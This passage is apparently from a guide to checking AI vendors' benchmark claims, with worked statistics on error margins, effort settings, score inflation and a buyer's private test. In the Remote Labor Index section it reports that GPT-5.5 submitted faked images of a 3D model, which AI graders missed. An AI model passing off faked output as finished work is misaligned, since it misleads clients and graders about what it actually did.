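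AI companies could not adopt the TPC's rules unchanged. TPC members publish everything about a test so that rivals can check it, but publishing an AI benchmark's questions can make them useless for testing the next model. A benchmark owner could split the questions at random into a public half, on which competitors would check the vendor's run, and a private half, which an auditor would run.

Comparing the two scores would also reveal some contamination. With 500 questions in each half and a score of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 percentage points. If a model scored more than 5 points higher on the public half, the auditor could ask the vendor to explain the gap before announcing the result.

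## Checking a launch table step by step

No auditor approves an AI company's launch table, so readers have to check it themselves. Three launches from late 2026 are good examples to practise on. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and Mythos is only for organisations that apply for access. OpenAI followed about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1.

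### Step 1: list the benchmarks

Start by writing down every benchmark in each table and marking those that appear in only one. These are some of the results that the three companies featured:

| Launch | Benchmarks | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2, AA-Briefcase, Remote Labor Index, CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | FrontierCode 2.0, Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Vals Science Index | Claude Fable 5.2 |
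| Ergo | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, AI SWE | Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models |

Readers can compare the two November launches on FrontierCode 2.0. They can also compare Ergo with GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, because OpenAI featured that benchmark in September. AI SWE is Amazon's private test, so no other company can publish a score on it.

A missing benchmark can have a good explanation. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, so a later model has almost no room to improve on them. Dropping a test on which the company's last model did badly is more worrying.

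Blank cells also affect a count of wins. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counts 15 lines of scores in Anthropic's table, with one of the two new Claude models ahead on 13. But several lines have no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, and AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, takes up two lines because it is scored in two ways. The count also combines Fable with Mythos, which leads on the cybersecurity and protein-design tests, so only Fable's wins are relevant to a buyer who can't get Mythos.

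### Step 2: compare scores for the same model

The next step is to look for a model that two companies have tested on the same benchmark. If the scores differ, the footnotes may show a different version, scaffold or set of tasks.

A vendor's lead can depend on which version of its model is compared. R&D World (2026) combined scores from Anthropic and OpenAI for the previous generation. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although they share an underlying model. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex CLI, so Anthropic led by 4.6 points with Mythos and 0.9 with Fable. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two Claude versions were only 0.3 points apart. Fable's safeguards may have interfered with some of Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, though chance could also explain part of the gap there.

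OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but according to a footnote, Fable's score leaves out nine tasks that a fallback model handled. Readers can check whether those tasks could close the gap. Putting them back into a benchmark of *n* tasks can raise Fable's score by at most 9/*n*, so if the benchmark has more than 163 tasks (9 / 0.055 ≈ 163.6), Astra stays ahead even if Fable solves all nine.

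A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its Intelligence Index on September 1, and its page for Fable 5.2, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, shows 65. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that Artificial Analysis changed the tests, weights and grading on September 4, so the two scores come from different versions of the index and the lower one does not show that Fable got worse.

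### Step 3: record how each company ran the test

For every important row, the reader can write down each product's version, effort setting, tools, number of attempts and grader, and ask the vendor for any that are missing.

Anthropic reports FrontierCode 2.0 scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) also gives Fable's score at maximum effort, which was only 45.7% even though each task cost $44.70 instead of $14.19. Using that score would have cut Fable's lead over Carbon from 8.0 points to 4.6 and its lead over Astra from 6.3 to 2.9. Carbon might also have scored higher at another setting.

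Anthropic also compared Fable with a version of Astra that OpenAI was about to replace. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam. The new version leads Fable by 5.5 points there, so GPT-6 Astra must have scored about the same as Fable. A similar improvement on FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering test, would erase Fable's 4.4-point lead.

Cost claims need the same checks. OpenAI says Astra got its 5.5-point lead at 5% of Fable's cost, but both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable must therefore have used roughly 20 times as many tokens, which suggests a very high effort setting. Franzen reports that Fable cost only $6.72 per task on FrontierCode at high effort, less than a sixth of its cost at maximum effort. If Fable ran at maximum effort on Agents' Last Exam and the same ratio applies, then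 at high effort it would cost about three times as much as Astra instead of 20 times, though its score might also change.

Budgets and graders can affect results just as much. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how many results a client would accept. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in tests earlier in the year, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of its projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Fable had a limit of $150 per project because of its higher token price, while the others had $50. But *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) reports that Fable cost only about twice as much per token as Opus, so its budget could buy about 1.5 times as many tokens.

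Humans graded those projects. When the organisers tried AI graders, they overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by about 2.5. In one case GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model. Scores from AI graders are therefore not comparable with scores from human graders, even if both rank the AI models in the same order.

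### Step 4: calculate the error margin

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 198 questions and 85% accuracy, that is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, is √2 times as large, or about 3.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7 points, so a smaller lead could be due to chance.

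The same formula shows how many tasks a benchmark needs before a claimed lead exceeds its margin:

| Claimed lead | Points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, Remote Labor Index | about 20 | about 40 |
| Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro, AI SWE | 6.8 | about 390 |
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCode 2.0 | 6.3 | about 480 |
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, FrontierSWE v2 | 4.4 | about 870 |

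The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so chance is very unlikely to explain the first lead. The other figures assume that each task is either passed or failed. FrontierCode gives partial credit, which usually makes scores less variable, so it may need fewer tasks.

A question-by-question comparison also needs fewer tasks, because both models tend to succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones. Suppose two models answer the same 198 questions:

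| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 160 | 14 |
| **A wrong** | 4 | 20 |

Model A scores 87.9% and B scores 82.8%, a lead of 5.1 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of 6.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. But the models got the same result on 180 questions, so the difference comes only from the other 18, which split 14 to 4 in A's favor. The standard error of the lead is therefore √(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/198) / 198, or 2.1 points, and the margin is 4.1 points, which is smaller than the lead. A vendor that ran both models can do this calculation, but a reader can't unless the vendor publishes the individual results or at least the four numbers in the table.

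Some testers publish margins of error. On the agent test in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% ± 4.7 and Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% ± 4.9. If those are 95% margins, the margin for the difference is √(4.7² + 4.9²), or about 6.8 points, so Sonnet's 2-point lead is too small to separate the two models.

One step is to check what a published margin covers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a score of 63.33% with a margin of ± 0.00. Repeated runs may have given identical scores, but a different set of questions could have given another result, and a margin of zero can't include that uncertainty.

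Small tests can produce large gains that are hard to interpret. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reports single-attempt scores of 71% for the newer model and 53% for the older one on 26 coding tasks. With one attempt per task, the margin of error on the difference would be about 26 points, larger than the 18-point gain. Neither score is possible from one attempt at each of 26 tasks, so the testers must have averaged several. Averaging reduces the noise from individual runs, but 26 tasks are still a small sample of programming work.

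A statistically clear lead can still be small. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives Fable a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 and second-placed Sonnet 5.5 an interval of 1,176 to 1,232. The intervals don't overlap, so Fable's first place looks secure. But under the usual Elo formula, a 67-point lead means winning only about 60% of direct comparisons.

### Step 5: look for independent scores

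Independent tests differ on which of the two November models is better. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first on its index and GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks Astra first on a set of 206 tasks but finds it weak at software engineering.

The mix of tasks may explain the disagreement. GDPx covers 11 fields where its designers expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out fields such as real estate. Its result for software engineering agrees with Anthropic's claim to lead in coding, but the evidence is weak because each field has only about 19 tasks if they are spread evenly.

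Both results could also be irrelevant to a buyer who needs finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested these two models and four others on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though Fable and Astra lead its general index of AI capabilities.

Another step is to check how independent a tester was. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 without payment before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. But METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. Its observations date from September 23, more than six weeks before the launch, so a careful reader would also ask whether Anthropic changed the model afterwards.

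### Step 6: adjust the lead

If a product has no independent score, a reader can test how much its reported score could be exaggerated before the product would lose its lead. Donahue compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher than outsiders'. The table applies that gap to the leads in the November launches.

| Claimed lead | Neither score inflated | Only the leader's score inflated | Both inflated equally |
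|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCode 2.0 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, FrontierSWE v2 | 4.4 | −0.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Fable 5.2, Agents' Last Exam | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, Remote Labor Index | about 20 | about 15 | about 20 |

Which column applies depends on who ran each product. If an independent tester ran both, neither score should be inflated by a vendor. If each maker ran its own product, both scores may be inflated by a similar amount. The middle column applies when a vendor ran its own product and took its rival's score from an independent leaderboard. OpenAI's comparison on Agents' Last Exam may be such a case, because Fable's score came from the benchmark's leaderboard. None of the columns covers a vendor that ran its rival's product badly, which would make the rival's score too low.

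The 5-point average is only a rough guide, because it comes from other benchmarks and a few very large gaps pulled it up. Readers can learn more by working out how large a gap would erase the lead and whether a gap that size is plausible on that benchmark. On FrontierSWE v2, a gap of 4.4 points would erase the lead, which is quite plausible on a programming test because the scaffold alone can shift a score by more than that.

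### Step 7: accept the lead, call it a tie or run a test

A reader can accept a lead if the settings match and the lead is larger than both the error margin and any plausible gap. If the lead fails either condition, the reader can treat it as a tie when the choice between the products matters little, or run a private test when the choice is expensive.

Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index is large enough to accept if the two models had comparable budgets. Its lead on FrontierSWE v2 is better treated as a tie, especially now that OpenAI has released a newer model. Astra's lead on Agents' Last Exam is also too uncertain to show which model does better work, but Astra could still be much cheaper after a correction for effort. Ergo is a good candidate for a private test because it beats Kimi on Amazon's tasks but loses to it on most public ones. Ergo and Kimi are both open-weight,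 so a buyer can run them on the same hardware.

A buyer's test should include cheaper models, because the best alternative to an expensive model may be a cheaper one from the same company. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus still does better on GDPval-AA and in AA-Briefcase's direct comparisons, where a judge assesses the finished work. On FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

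### A small test for a buyer

In a small published test, 3h4x gave two Claude models ten tasks each, ran every task three times and had a program grade the results. An earlier, easier set of tasks had failed to distinguish the models because both scored 30 out of 30.

The project behind the web framework Ruby on Rails ran 21 tasks three times on each of 17 models (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both passed 58 of 63 runs (92%), but Fable cost $75 and Opus cost $120. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 84%, 8 points less. Even if all 63 runs were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points, and the true margin is wider because repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results. The test was too small to show which of these models was more accurate, but the difference in cost was useful to anyone with similar work.

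A buyer choosing between a current product and a new one could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the rule in advance.** For example, switch only if the new product completes at least 10 percentage points more tasks, or the same number at half the cost. Also set a minimum success rate, since neither product may be good enough.
2. **Draw about 60 tasks at random from recent work.** Don't pick tasks that the current product failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so even an identical product would appear to do better on them.
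3. **Try a few spare tasks first.** If both products pass or fail nearly all of them, find work of a different difficulty before drawing the main set.
4. **Run both products with the tools, settings and budget that staff will actually use.** Three runs per task show how reliable each product is.
5. **Hide which product did the work.** Have the people who would use the results grade them against written criteria, and remove product names.
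6. **Compare the products task by task.** Count a task as solved if at least two of the three runs pass, and record cost, time and the hours people spent on repairs.

Suppose both products solve 28 of the 60 tasks and both fail on 12. The new product alone solves another 15, and the current one alone solves another 5. In total, the new product solves 43 tasks (72%) and the current one 33 (55%). If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence for switching. A split of 12 to 8 would not be good evidence for switching, and the buyer could then choose on price.

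Running 60 tasks three times each makes 180 runs per product. Those runs would cost about $210 at Fable 5.1's average cost in the Ruby on Rails test, but about $8,000 at Fable 5.2's cost per task on FrontierCode with maximum effort. Testing the cheaper settings first can save most of that money if one of them is good enough.

### The steps in brief

| Step | Warning sign | What to ask the vendor |
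|---|---|---|
| 1. List the benchmarks | Blank cells for a strong rival, or a test missing since the last launch | Which other tests did you run, and why did you leave them out? |
| 2. Compare scores for the same model | Two companies' scores differ by more than chance | Did both runs use the same tasks and benchmark version? |
| 3. Record the settings | Different effort, budgets or graders | Can a customer buy this exact set-up, and what does it cost? |
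| 4. Calculate the margin | A narrow lead on a few dozen tasks | On how many tasks did only one product succeed? |
| 5. Find independent scores | Outside tests reverse the order | Who ran the test, and could you edit the report? |
| 6. Adjust the lead | A gap of a few points would erase it | Who ran the rival, and how did you check its settings? |
| 7. Decide | The lead comes from work unlike the buyer's | Can we try both products on our own tasks before signing? |
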